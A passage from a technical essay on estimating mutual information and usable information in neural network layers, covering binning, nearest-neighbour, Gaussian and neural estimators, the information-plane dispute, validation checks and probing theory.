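Binning makes two errors, in opposite directions. It treats all vectors in a cell as identical, which can lower the estimate but never raise it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that with exact cell probabilities, fine enough bins would bring the estimate as close as desired to the true value. In practice the probabilities come from counts, and chance unevenness in the counts can be mistaken for a relationship, as it was in the confusion matrices, which raises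 the estimate. With $B$ cells in use, $K$ categories and $N$ images, the average inflation is roughly $(B-1)(K-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits. For a single unit with 20 bins, two categories and 1,500 images, that is a negligible 0.009 bits.

Binning is therefore reasonable for single units. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, used it to follow category information through VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. They sampled 250 units from each layer and recorded their activations for 1,500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then sorted the activations into 20 bins of equal width and corrected for the inflation. The average information per unit stayed low for about half the network's depth, rose in the last convolutional layers and jumped in the final layers of the network. An untrained copy showed no trend.

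The rise means that a single unit carries a larger share of the information about the category. Later layers can't hold more of this information in total than earlier ones, since each layer computes its activations from the previous one.

I would be more careful with the size of these numbers than with the trend.

ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 categories. If the 1,500 photographs were drawn from it at random, they would cover about 780 categories, most with only one or two photographs. The formula for the inflation would then give about 7 bits, but 20 bins can carry at most 4.3 bits. The approximation therefore fails, and corrections of the same kind become unreliable. The comparison between the two networks is safer because it uses the same sample size and the same bins for both. Muratore and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on ten categories, and the classifiers' accuracy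 increased over the same later layers.

The method fails when applied to many units at once. Dividing 30 activations into ten bins each gives $10^{30}$ cells, so with 10,000 samples, almost every sample is alone in its cell. (Even if each activation used only two of its ten bins, equally often and independently of the others, the expected number of pairs of samples sharing a cell would be 0.05.) A cell with one sample contains only one label, so the cell appears to determine the label, and the estimate is the full entropy $H(Y)$, which here is 1 bit, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip.

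No general rule gives the right bin size. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, simulated 10,000 pairs of a three-valued label and a single number, using two distributions that differed only in shape. The best bins held about 100 samples for one shape and about 600 for the other, and an experimenter could not have known which to use from the sample size or the label frequencies. Bins with fewer samples overestimated the mutual information, and bins with more underestimated it. If an estimate keeps rising as the bins get finer, the sample is too small for bins of that size.

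### Nearest neighbours

Continuous activations almost never repeat exactly, but the distances between samples show how dense the data is in each region. Ross uses these distances to compare the density of one category with the density of all the data.

For each photograph $i$, his method finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest photograph with the same label, where $k$ is a small number such as 3. It then counts how many photographs with any label lie within that distance, and calls this number $m_i$. If $N_{y_i}$ is the number of photographs that share the label of photograph $i$, the estimate in nats is

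$$\hat I = \psi(N)+\psi(k)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\psi(N_{y_i})+\psi(m_i)\big].$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If we replaced $\psi$ with the logarithm, each term would be $\ln\frac{k/N_{y_i}}{m_i/N}$, where $k/N_{y_i}$ is the fraction of the category inside the neighbourhood and $m_i/N$ is the fraction of all photographs inside it. This ratio estimates $p(r\mid y)/p(r)$, and the average logarithm of the true ratio is the mutual information.

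Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 photographs show birds, and $k=3$. If the three photographs nearest to a bird photograph all show birds, it contributes 1 bit. If its third-nearest bird is only its sixth-nearest photograph overall, it contributes −0.13 bits. When the label is unrelated to the activations, positive and negative contributions cancel on average, but they would not cancel with plain logarithms.

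*Information Theory Filters for Wavelet Packet Coefficient Selection*, a paper on detecting types of corrosion from sound, describes a more direct version, which estimates the entropy of all the vectors and the entropy within each class separately, then subtracts. Ross's version uses one neighbourhood for both densities, so part of the error cancels.

He took this idea from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004), whose method is for two continuous variables, such as a bird's activations and its wingspan. It measures the distance between two birds as the larger of their distances in activations and in wingspan, and finds each bird's $k$-th nearest neighbour. It then counts how many other birds lie closer than this distance in activations alone ($n_r$) and in wingspan alone ($n_w$). With angle brackets for the average over birds,

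$$\hat I = \psi(k)+\psi(N)-\big\langle\psi(n_r+1)+\psi(n_w+1)\big\rangle.$$

*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains this indirect approach by noting that the errors in three separately estimated entropies would probably not cancel.

Kraskov and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4, since a larger $k$ reduces random error but blurs the density. To test only whether two variables are independent, they allow $k$ to be as large as half the sample. Their estimates were zero, within statistical error, for every independent pair they tried, although they could not prove that this always holds. They also warn about ties, which are common in networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) because these units output exactly zero whenever their input is negative. Adding noise of about $10^{-10}$ to the data before looking for neighbours breaks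 the ties.

The method assumes that the density is constant within each neighbourhood. It failed outright on one very skewed distribution, but it gave excellent results once Kraskov and colleagues took the logarithm of both variables. Taking the logarithm of each variable is reversible, so it leaves the true mutual information unchanged. An estimate that changes a lot under such a transformation is therefore suspect.

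Strong relationships also violate the assumption, because the samples then lie along a thin curve that fills only a small part of each neighbourhood. In *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) prove that the number of samples these methods need grows exponentially with the true mutual information. For two scalar variables that share 20 bits, the methods need at least several hundred thousand samples. Gao et al. reduce the problem by fitting a tilted box to each neighbourhood. Estimates of information about a category rarely run into this limit, because that information cannot exceed the category's entropy. For fifty balanced categories the entropy is 5.64 bits, so the exponential factor is at most $2^{5.64}$, or 50.

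When estimating information about a category, the number of dimensions is the greater problem. Suppose one unit is at +1 for every bird and −1 for everything else, while the layer's other 2,047 units are independent noise with a standard normal distribution. If half the photographs show birds, the activations carry 1 bit about the label. But the noise contributes about 4,000 to the squared distance between two photographs' activations, with a standard deviation of more than 100, while a difference in label adds only 4. With 10,000 photographs, a bird's nearest neighbours are birds only about 53% of the time, and Ross's estimate is roughly a tenth of a bit. A regularised linear probe could easily find the informative unit. Reducing the number of dimensions first can help, but it may also discard the information about the label.

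### Gaussian formulas

If two variables are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, their mutual information is exactly $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits. For a category, the corresponding formula treats the vectors of each class, and all the vectors together, as normally distributed:

$$\hat I_{\text{Gauss}} = \tfrac12\log_2|\Sigma| - \tfrac12\sum_y p(y)\log_2|\Sigma_y|,$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix of all the vectors and $|\Sigma_y|$ that of class $y$. The formula is fast and needs no bins or neighbours. It uses nothing except means and covariances.

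Suppose a unit takes the values +1 and −1 equally often for birds, and a standard normal value for everything else. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives 0 bits. But a standard normal variable has zero probability of being exactly +1 or −1, so the label can be read from the unit's value, and the true mutual information is 1 bit when the classes are balanced.

The formula can also give an estimate that is far too high. If birds have a mean of +10 and non-birds a mean of −10, both with variance 1, the total variance is 101 and the estimate is $\tfrac12\log_2 101 = 3.3$ bits for a label with 1 bit of entropy. The estimate is wrong because two distant clusters together are far from a normal distribution. This error is easy to spot because mutual information can't exceed $H(Y)$, but the zero in the previous example is a possible value, so nothing about it reveals the mistake.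 The formula also can't be used directly when a class has fewer examples than the layer has units, because the class's covariance matrix then has a determinant of zero. Researchers can regularise the matrix, but the estimate then depends on how strongly they do so.

### Neural lower bounds

Another group of methods trains a network, called a *critic*, to distinguish real pairs of vectors and labels from mismatched ones, in which the label comes from a randomly chosen other input. The critic gives each pair a score $T(r,y)$. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, compare the three best-known versions. MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, maximises

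$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[e^{T}],$$

and NWJ, which takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[e^{T-1}].$$

InfoNCE, which Song and Ermon call CPC, takes a batch of $n$ real pairs and scores how well a positive function $f$ picks out the right label for each vector from the $n$ labels in the batch:

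$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{f(r_i,y_i)}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n f(r_i,y_j)}\right].$$

All three are lower bounds on the mutual information, in nats, if the averages are exact. With a finite sample, the MINE and NWJ estimates can exceed the true value. McAllester and Stratos describe an extreme case in which a critic gives a huge score to every real pair in the sample and zero to every mismatched one. The MINE estimate then equals the huge score, regardless of the true mutual information. If the estimate keeps rising on the training pairs while it falls on new ones, the critic has memorised the sample.

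For a category, there is little reason to prefer MINE or NWJ to a classifier. Any critic can be converted into one by setting

$$q(y\mid r)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{T(r,y)}}{Z(r)},\qquad Z(r)=\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{T(r,y')}.$$

The bound from this classifier's cross-entropy is $\mathbb{E}[T]-\mathbb{E}[\ln Z(R)]$, while the MINE bound for the same critic is $\mathbb{E}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}[Z(R)]$. The classifier's bound is at least as high as the MINE bound because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The NWJ bound is never higher than the MINE bound, because $\ln u\le u/e$. The classifier also sums over the $K$ labels exactly, while the other two depend on a random sample of mismatched pairs.

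An InfoNCE estimate can't exceed $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of samples in a batch, because the denominator includes the score of the right label, which keeps the fraction from exceeding $n$. With 128 samples, the limit is 7 bits, which is high enough for a label with 50 classes, whose entropy is at most 5.64 bits. The estimate still falls short, because a batch of 128 contains several inputs with the same label, and no critic can tell these apart by label. For 50 balanced classes that the layer encodes perfectly, the best possible critic gives about 5.3 bits instead of 5.64. The limit quickly becomes too low for measuring information about the whole input, since telling 10,000 photographs apart already takes 13.3 bits.

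### What the sample size allows

Song and Ermon show that the variance of the NWJ estimate, even with a perfect critic, is at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n},$$

where $I$ is the true information in nats and $n$ is the number of mismatched pairs. The same limit applies to MINE when $n$ is large. The cause is the average of $e^T$ over mismatched pairs, because rare pairs with enormous scores make up most of it and a small sample usually contains none of them.

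With $n=128$ and a balanced two-way label that the layer encodes perfectly, the smallest possible standard deviation of the estimate is 0.13 bits. With 50 classes it is 0.9 bits, which is too large for a single batch to be useful. If the layer carries 20 bits about the whole input, it is about 130 bits, so the estimate is worthless. For a perfectly encoded balanced category, $e^I$ equals the number of classes $K$, so the number of mismatched pairs needs to be much larger than $K$.

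Song and Ermon also propose a remedy called SMILE, which limits how large $e^T$ can get in the average over mismatched pairs. In their tests, its variance was up to nearly a hundred times smaller than that of NWJ, with a similar average error. But the limit introduces its own error, and the result may no longer be a lower bound.

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit that no cleverer estimator can remove. They consider any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a number which, with 99% probability, is no higher than the true mutual information, whatever distribution the samples come from. For $N$ of at least 50, they show that this number is, with at least 96% probability, no higher than

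$$2\ln N+5 \text{ nats}.$$

The proof uses the birthday problem. Suppose someone collects 10,000 photographs and all are different. The supply could be unlimited, but it could also be ten billion photographs, because a random draw of 10,000 from that many contains a repeat only about 0.5% of the time. Ten billion photographs have an entropy of at most 33 bits, so a cautious procedure can't certify much more than that. The formula gives a limit of 34 bits for 10,000 samples, and doubling it would take more than a billion samples.

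This limit is irrelevant to ordinary categories, because even with 50 samples the ceiling is 18.5 bits, the entropy of more than 300,000 equally common classes. It matters for claims about how much a layer retains of the whole image or text, where the true value may be hundreds of bits. A low ceiling on certified bounds doesn't rule out good estimates without a guarantee, and McAllester and Stratos go on to propose such estimates.

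### The information-plane dispute

Conclusions about mutual information can depend heavily on the estimator, as a well-known controversy shows. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted each layer's information about the input, $I(X;R)$, against its information about the label, $I(Y;R)$, as a small network trained. This plot is called the information plane. They reported that both quantities rose early in training, and that the information about the input then slowly fell. They interpreted the fall as the network compressing its input, and argued that this compression explains why networks perform well on new data.

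They computed both quantities by binning. A network without randomness always gives the same activations for the same input, so knowing the input leaves no uncertainty about the bins. The binned estimate of $I(X;R)$ is therefore the entropy of the bins. It falls when activations concentrate in fewer bins, even if every input still has distinct activations.

Their hidden units used the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and +1. If a single unit computes $\tanh(wx)$ for a standard normal input $x$, and its range is divided into 30 equal bins, the entropy of the binned output is about 4.9 bits when $w=1$. When $w=50$, 97% of the outputs land in the two outermost bins and the entropy is about 1.3 bits. The function is still reversible in exact arithmetic, so the unit has lost no information about $x$. Weights often grow during training, and this growth is enough to produce apparent compression.

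In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe and colleagues repeated the analysis with other activation functions. Networks with ReLUs, whose output doesn't level off for large inputs, generally showed no such compression phase, and some networks generalised well without one. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the true value of $I(X;R)$ in these networks is typically infinite if the inputs are continuous, and constant if there are finitely many inputs and the network keeps them distinct, so it can't fall gradually during training. They added a little noise to the activations, which makes $I(X;R)$ finite and allows it to vary, and found that the falls they observed came from activations of the same class clustering together.

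Clustering is a real change and may well matter, but the original claim was about lost information, and the evidence for it came from the bin width and the shape of tanh. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, cite this episode when they call existing estimators brittle. The label axis of the plot avoids the problem of infinite values, since $I(Y;R)$ can't exceed $H(Y)$, but badly chosen bins can still distort the estimate.

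### Tests with known answers

An estimator's accuracy is easiest to judge on data whose mutual information is known. McAllester and Stratos used pairs of 128-dimensional normal vectors, for which the exact value can be calculated from the correlation. They trained every estimator for 3,000 steps of 128 samples each and tuned its settings using the true mutual information, so the results show each method at its best. The table converts their figures from nats to bits.

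| Estimator | True value 6.0 | True value 26.6 | True value 153.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 3.7 | 13.5 | 49.9 |
| NWJ | 2.9 | 13.3 | 72.8 |
| InfoNCE | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Difference of entropies | 6.0 | 26.5 | 150.3 |

The three neural bounds gave estimates of at most two thirds of the true information, even at 6 bits, which is just above the entropy of 50 balanced categories. The last row shows the method that McAllester and Stratos propose, which fits one probability model to the first variable alone and another to the first variable given the second, then takes the difference between their cross-entropies. The result can be too high or too low, for the same reason that the estimated gain over a control function can. The method's near-perfect scores are partly due to the test, because the model in that row was a normal distribution and the data were also normally distributed. A logistic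 model did about equally well.

Song and Ermon's results show that the accuracy of an estimate can depend heavily on how well the model matches the data. They estimated the mutual information between two normally distributed 20-dimensional vectors, then estimated it again after cubing every number in one of them, which leaves the true value unchanged. A method that fits flexible probability models to the data was the most accurate before the cubing and did poorly after it.

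Czyż and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, built a set of tests on this principle. They start from distributions with known mutual information and transform them with invertible functions, which gives known answers for data with long tails, many dimensions or only a few informative coordinates. Lee and Rhee (2024) constructed a benchmark from real images and texts by drawing pairs from the same category, such as two photographs of birds. If each photograph reveals its category and the pair shares nothing else, the mutual information between the two is exactly $H(Y)$. Drawing the second photograph from the wrong category a set fraction of the time lowers this value by a known amount. With two balanced categories and a 10% error rate, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, the same as for the noisy bird unit. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) provides data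 with adjustable mutual information across several types of input.

Tests on real images have revealed failures that don't appear in tests on normal distributions. Song and Ermon tested several estimators on photographs and handwritten digits. The true mutual information is unknown for these images, so they checked whether the estimates satisfied relationships that must hold between the true values. No estimator passed all the tests. In one test, the estimate for two independent pairs of images should have been twice the estimate for one pair. MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE passed only when the second image in each pair was almost entirely masked. When more of it was visible, their estimates for two pairs were close to those for one. The method based on probability models passed this test, but it gave positive estimates for images that shared no information.

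### A validation routine

Before trusting an estimate for a category, researchers can check directly whether the estimator works on the layer they are studying. A benchmark can't show this, because each layer has its own dimensions and sample size.

1. **Shuffle the labels.** Assign the labels to the wrong inputs at random and run the whole procedure again, including any choice of bins or training of critics. The true value is now zero. McAllester and Stratos did this with pairs of related news articles: their estimate was 120 bits for the real pairs and −2.4 for the shuffled ones. Repeating the shuffle a few dozen times gives the average error and its spread. If the average is a small fraction of the real estimate, subtracting it is a reasonable correction. If it is close to $H(Y)$, as with the 30 binned activations, the estimate is useless and no subtraction will rescue it. Where several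 photographs show the same heron, they should move together, or the shuffle will destroy a dependence that the real data contain.

2. **Plant a known amount of information.** Keep the real activations and invent a label. For instance, pick a random direction in activation space, label the inputs above the median "1" and the rest "0", and then flip each label with probability $f$. The activations now carry exactly $1-h(f)$ bits about the invented label: 1 bit with no flips, 0.53 with 10% and 0.19 with 25%. An estimator should recover all three values. It is worth repeating the test with a label that depends on the product of two activations, since an estimator may detect one kind of relationship and miss the other. Recovering planted information doesn't prove that the estimator would find every real relationship, but failing to recover it makes a low score for the real category uninformative.

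3. **Vary the sample size.** Run the estimate on an eighth, a quarter and half of the data as well as on all of it. Binning estimates typically fall as the sample grows, because the inflation shrinks, and nearest-neighbour estimates often rise, because the neighbourhoods do. If the curve is still moving at the full sample size, the final value is provisional. A flat curve is not enough by itself. The 30 binned activations would give the full $H(Y)$ at every sample size, and only the shuffled labels would reveal the error.

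4. **Compare with the classifier.** The true value lies between the classifier bound and $H(Y)$, apart from sampling error. In the example with 2,047 noisy units, a linear probe would give a bound close to 1 bit, which proves that the nearest-neighbour estimate of a tenth of a bit is wrong. When an estimate is well above the classifier bound and passes the other checks, the probe may have missed something, and a more flexible probe is the natural next test.

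## Why total information says little, and how usable information differs

In many networks, the total information $I(Y;R)$ that a layer carries about the label must equal the amount carried by the raw input. Even an exact estimate therefore can't show whether the network has done anything with the category. Usable information can, because it measures what a decoder with stated limits could learn about the label from the layer.

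### A layer cannot carry more than its input

Let $X$ be the network's input and $R=f(X)$ the vector at some layer. Anyone who has $X$ can compute $R$, so having both is no better than having $X$ alone. Extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so

$$H(Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid X,R) \le H(Y\mid R).$$

Subtracting each side from $H(Y)$ gives the *data-processing inequality*:

$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;X).$$

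Pimentel and colleagues apply this inequality twice to prove that a language model's vectors carry as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. If the network gives every input a different vector, a large enough lookup table $g$ can turn each vector back into its input. Using the table is also a form of processing, so

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;g(R)) \le I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X),$$

and all the terms must be equal. In their case $X$ is a sentence and $R$ is the sequence of vectors that BERT computes for it.

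This argument does not depend on training. In the balanced set of bird photographs, annotators mislabelled 5% at random. If each photograph determines its correct label, the pixels carry 0.71 bits of information about the annotators' label. Every layer that keeps the photographs distinct carries the same amount, whether the classifier is trained or untrained, and so does an encrypted copy of the image files.

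Comparing the representation with a control function doesn't avoid the problem. If the control keeps only the identity $W$ of a word, perfect probes would give a gain of $I(Y;X\mid W)$. This is the information about $Y$ that the rest of the sentence adds to the word's identity, and it is the same for every model that gives different sentences different representations.

### Whether networks keep their inputs distinct

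Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two vectors coincide, arguing that an exact match between vectors of real numbers is infinitely unlikely. They ignored the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. With probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token.

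The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough (real-analytic) that this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same vector with probability zero. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weights that has volume, but it can't reduce that volume to zero, so training doesn't make the vectors coincide either.

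Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no match in any model or layer they tested. The threshold for a match was a distance of 0.000001, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. Their inversion algorithm recovered 100 prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, though it needed the vectors at every position and a copy of the model. They conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails.

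The theorem assumes real numbers, however, and a computer can represent only finitely many of them. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. Each token in a prompt is one of about 128,000 and takes about 17 bits to specify, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits. There are therefore more such prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. Five billion comparisons are far too few to rule out shared vectors. But sharing noticeably reduces $I(Y;R)$ only if the prompts that share a vector have different labels and are common enough.

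Low precision can be a practical problem too. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no coincidences after rounding the activations of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models to 8 bits, but a modest number after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the *weights* to 4 bits, but that doesn't round the activations themselves. Von Strauss also notes that the proof doesn't cover common training practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision updates.

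For many probing studies, the choice of token matters more than precision. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. At the start of a sentence, "love" therefore has the same vector whether it is a noun ("love is blind") or a verb ("love your neighbour"), and no probe can determine its part of speech from that vector alone. Only the last token's vector depends on the whole prompt. BERT reads in both directions, so Pimentel and colleagues could reasonably assume that each word's vector identifies its sentence.

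Image classifiers may give different photographs the same vector, because many use ReLUs and many average over positions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem. But even if a classifier loses information, total information is still a poor measure of what it has learned. Since $I(Y;R)$ never rises from one layer to the next, the raw pixels always score at least as high as any layer of any classifier.

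### Information for a reader with limits

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the reader to a *predictive family* $\mathcal V$, a set of functions from which the reader has to choose. Each function $f$ takes a vector $r$, or a blank input $\varnothing$ if the reader has no vector, and returns a probability for every label. The family might be all logistic regressions, or all networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest cross-entropy that the family can reach with the vector:

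$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right].$$

(The symbol $\inf$ means the minimum, or the value that the family can approach without reaching it.) The lowest cross-entropy without the vector is $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$, and usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

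Xu and colleagues require the family to satisfy *optional ignorance*. If some function in the family can output a given distribution over the labels, the family must also contain a function that outputs that distribution for every input. Logistic regression meets this condition because all its weights on the activations can be set to zero, leaving only the constant term. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative, because the family always contains a function that ignores the vector and matches the best prediction made without it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals $I(Y;R)$.

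Logistic regression with a constant term can output the label's base rates, so its $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ equals $H(Y)$. Subtracting a probe's test loss from $H(Y)$ then gives both a lower bound on $I(Y;R)$ and an estimate of $I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)$ for the probe's model family.

If a family of predictors can't output the base rates, the usable information can exceed the label's entropy. Suppose the family can only assign "bird" a probability of 99% or 1%, and one unit perfectly separates birds from everything else in a balanced set. The lowest average loss is 3.33 bits without the vector and 0.01 bits with it, so the usable information is about 3.3 bits, even though the label's entropy is 1 bit.

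Usable information depends on direction, which is why its notation has an arrow. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. For a family limited to fast algorithms, the primes therefore provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

For neural networks, the most important property of usable information is that computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. If the public key is known, someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so they carry as much mutual information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does. A family of ordinary language-processing functions can extract almost none of this information from the encrypted messages, but can extract it after decryption. *Data Checklist*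 (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

Applying a function from the family $\mathcal V$ to $t(R)$ is the same as applying to $R$ a function that first computes $t$ and then applies the member of $\mathcal V$. Computing $t$ in advance therefore helps only if some of these combined functions are outside $\mathcal V$. Usable information about a category can rise from layer to layer, while mutual information stays level or falls, because the layers compute transformations that the probe can't.

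### The exclusive-or example

The earlier pair of units is a small example of this effect. Together they carried 1 bit about the label "bird", but a linear probe could use none of it. Their activations, $A$ and $B$, are independent fair bits. The label $Y$ is 1 for a non-bird, which is any input where exactly one unit fires, so $Y$ is the exclusive or (XOR) of $A$ and $B$.

A logistic probe computes a score $z = w_0 + w_1A + w_2B$ and gives $Y=1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Write $\ell(u)=\log_2(1+e^{-u})$. The loss is then $\ell(z)$ when the label is 1 and $\ell(-z)$ when it is 0. The four combinations of $A$ and $B$ are equally likely, so the average loss satisfies

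$$\tfrac14\big[\ell(z_{01})+\ell(z_{10})+\ell(-z_{00})+\ell(-z_{11})\big] \ge \ell\!\left(\frac{z_{01}+z_{10}-z_{00}-z_{11}}{4}\right) = \ell(0) = 1.$$

The inequality holds because $\ell$ is convex, so the average of its values is never below its value at the average. The scores cancel because $z_{01}+z_{10}$ and $z_{00}+z_{11}$ both equal $2w_0+w_1+w_2$. The best possible loss is therefore 1 bit, which the probe reaches by ignoring both activations, so the usable information is 0 bits.

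Now suppose the next layer keeps $A$ and $B$ and adds a third activation, their product $AB$.

| $A$ | $B$ | $AB$ | $Y$ | $A+B-2AB$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, a weighted sum of the three activations, equals the label. A logistic probe that multiplies this sum by 20 and subtracts 10 has a loss below 0.0001 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is now the full bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because $A$ and $B$ already determined the product.

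### Testing a claim of absence

A low probe score doesn't show that $I(Y;R)$ is small, but once the family is fixed, the best achievable loss is a definite number, and the remaining question is how well a sample of size $N$ reveals it. Let $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ be the estimate from the predictors in $\mathcal V$ that have the lowest loss on that sample, with and without the vector. Xu and colleagues prove that if all log-probabilities lie between $-b$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

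$$\big|I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)-\hat I_{\mathcal V}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak R_N + 2b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

in nats. The term $\mathfrak R_N$ is the family's *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on $N$ samples. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Since the bound holds in both directions, a small estimate from a large enough sample shows that no predictor in the family could get much from the layer.

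The sample may need to be very large. For logistic probes whose scores stay between −4.6 and 4.6, so that they never give a label less than a 1% chance, 10,000 photographs leave a margin of error of about 0.6 bits at 95% confidence. That is too wide to be useful for a label with 1 bit of entropy. A million photographs reduce the margin to 0.06 bits.

A rougher check needs less data. The lowest loss that the family can reach on its training set is on average too low, because the predictor has fitted chance patterns in that set, so this loss gives an upper estimate of $I_{\mathcal V}$. The same predictor's loss on a test set is on average too high, so it gives a lower estimate. Apart from sampling error, $I_{\mathcal V}$ lies between the two. If both estimates are close to zero, this family can extract almost no information about $Y$ from the layer. If the probe has memorised its training set,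 the upper estimate is the full $H(Y)$, and the check can't show that usable information is absent.

Estimating usable information assumes that training finds the best predictor in the family. Standard algorithms do this for logistic regression, but it is not guaranteed for large models, as Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a study of how product listings influence AI shopping agents. We can therefore test the claim that no logistic regression can predict a category from a layer, but in practice not the same claim about every network with a billion weights. Frey and Ethayarajh add that the training and held-out data must come from the same distribution.

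### Single inputs, features and whole layers

Usable information is an average over inputs, and its contribution from each input can be instructive. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the *pointwise* version for an input with vector $r$ and label $y$ as

$$\mathrm{PVI}(r\to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[r](y),$$

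where $g$ is the best predictor without the vector and $g'$ the best with it. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a bird. Without the activations, stating that a photograph shows a bird takes 3.3 bits. If the probe gives "bird" a probability of 80% for a photograph of a heron, stating it takes 0.3 bits, and the pointwise value is 3 bits. If the probe gives a hummingbird only 2%, the pointwise value is −2.3 bits, because for this photograph the reader would have done better to ignore the activations.

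Sorting photographs by this value shows which birds the family can identify from the layer, and very negative values may point to labelling mistakes. Frey and Ethayarajh caution that the average over a subset, such as all the herons, isn't the usable information for herons, because the predictors are trained on the full distribution.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used the measure to ask how much computation a feature requires. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier that they trained on ImageNet. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and its value $z$ for a photograph is a number instead of a category. Mutual information would be useless here. Since $z$ is a function of the second-to-last layer, which is itself a function of each earlier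 layer, every layer determines $z$ completely. Fel and colleagues instead define a feature's complexity as

$$C(z) = 1-\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal V}(R_l\to z),$$

where $R_l$ is the representation at layer $l$ and $\mathcal V$ is a family of linear probes. A feature that linear probes can read only near the end of the network gets a high score.

The simplest features respond to colours such as those of sky and grass, to lines and to blurred backgrounds. The most complex respond to details such as whiskers and insect legs. Complex features also tend to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. This correlation may be partly an artefact, because complexity and time of emergence are both measured with linear probes. A feature that is hard to fit for another reason, such as rarely being active, would seem both complex and late to emerge.

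The features that contribute most to the network's decisions are mostly simple by the end of training, but they were not after the first pass through the data. The most important features also became readable at earlier layers during training. Fel and colleagues interpret this as the network finding shorter ways to compute them. But their measure assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which they concede is clearly false early in training. Some of the apparent simplification could therefore be features changing from a nonlinear format to a linear one.

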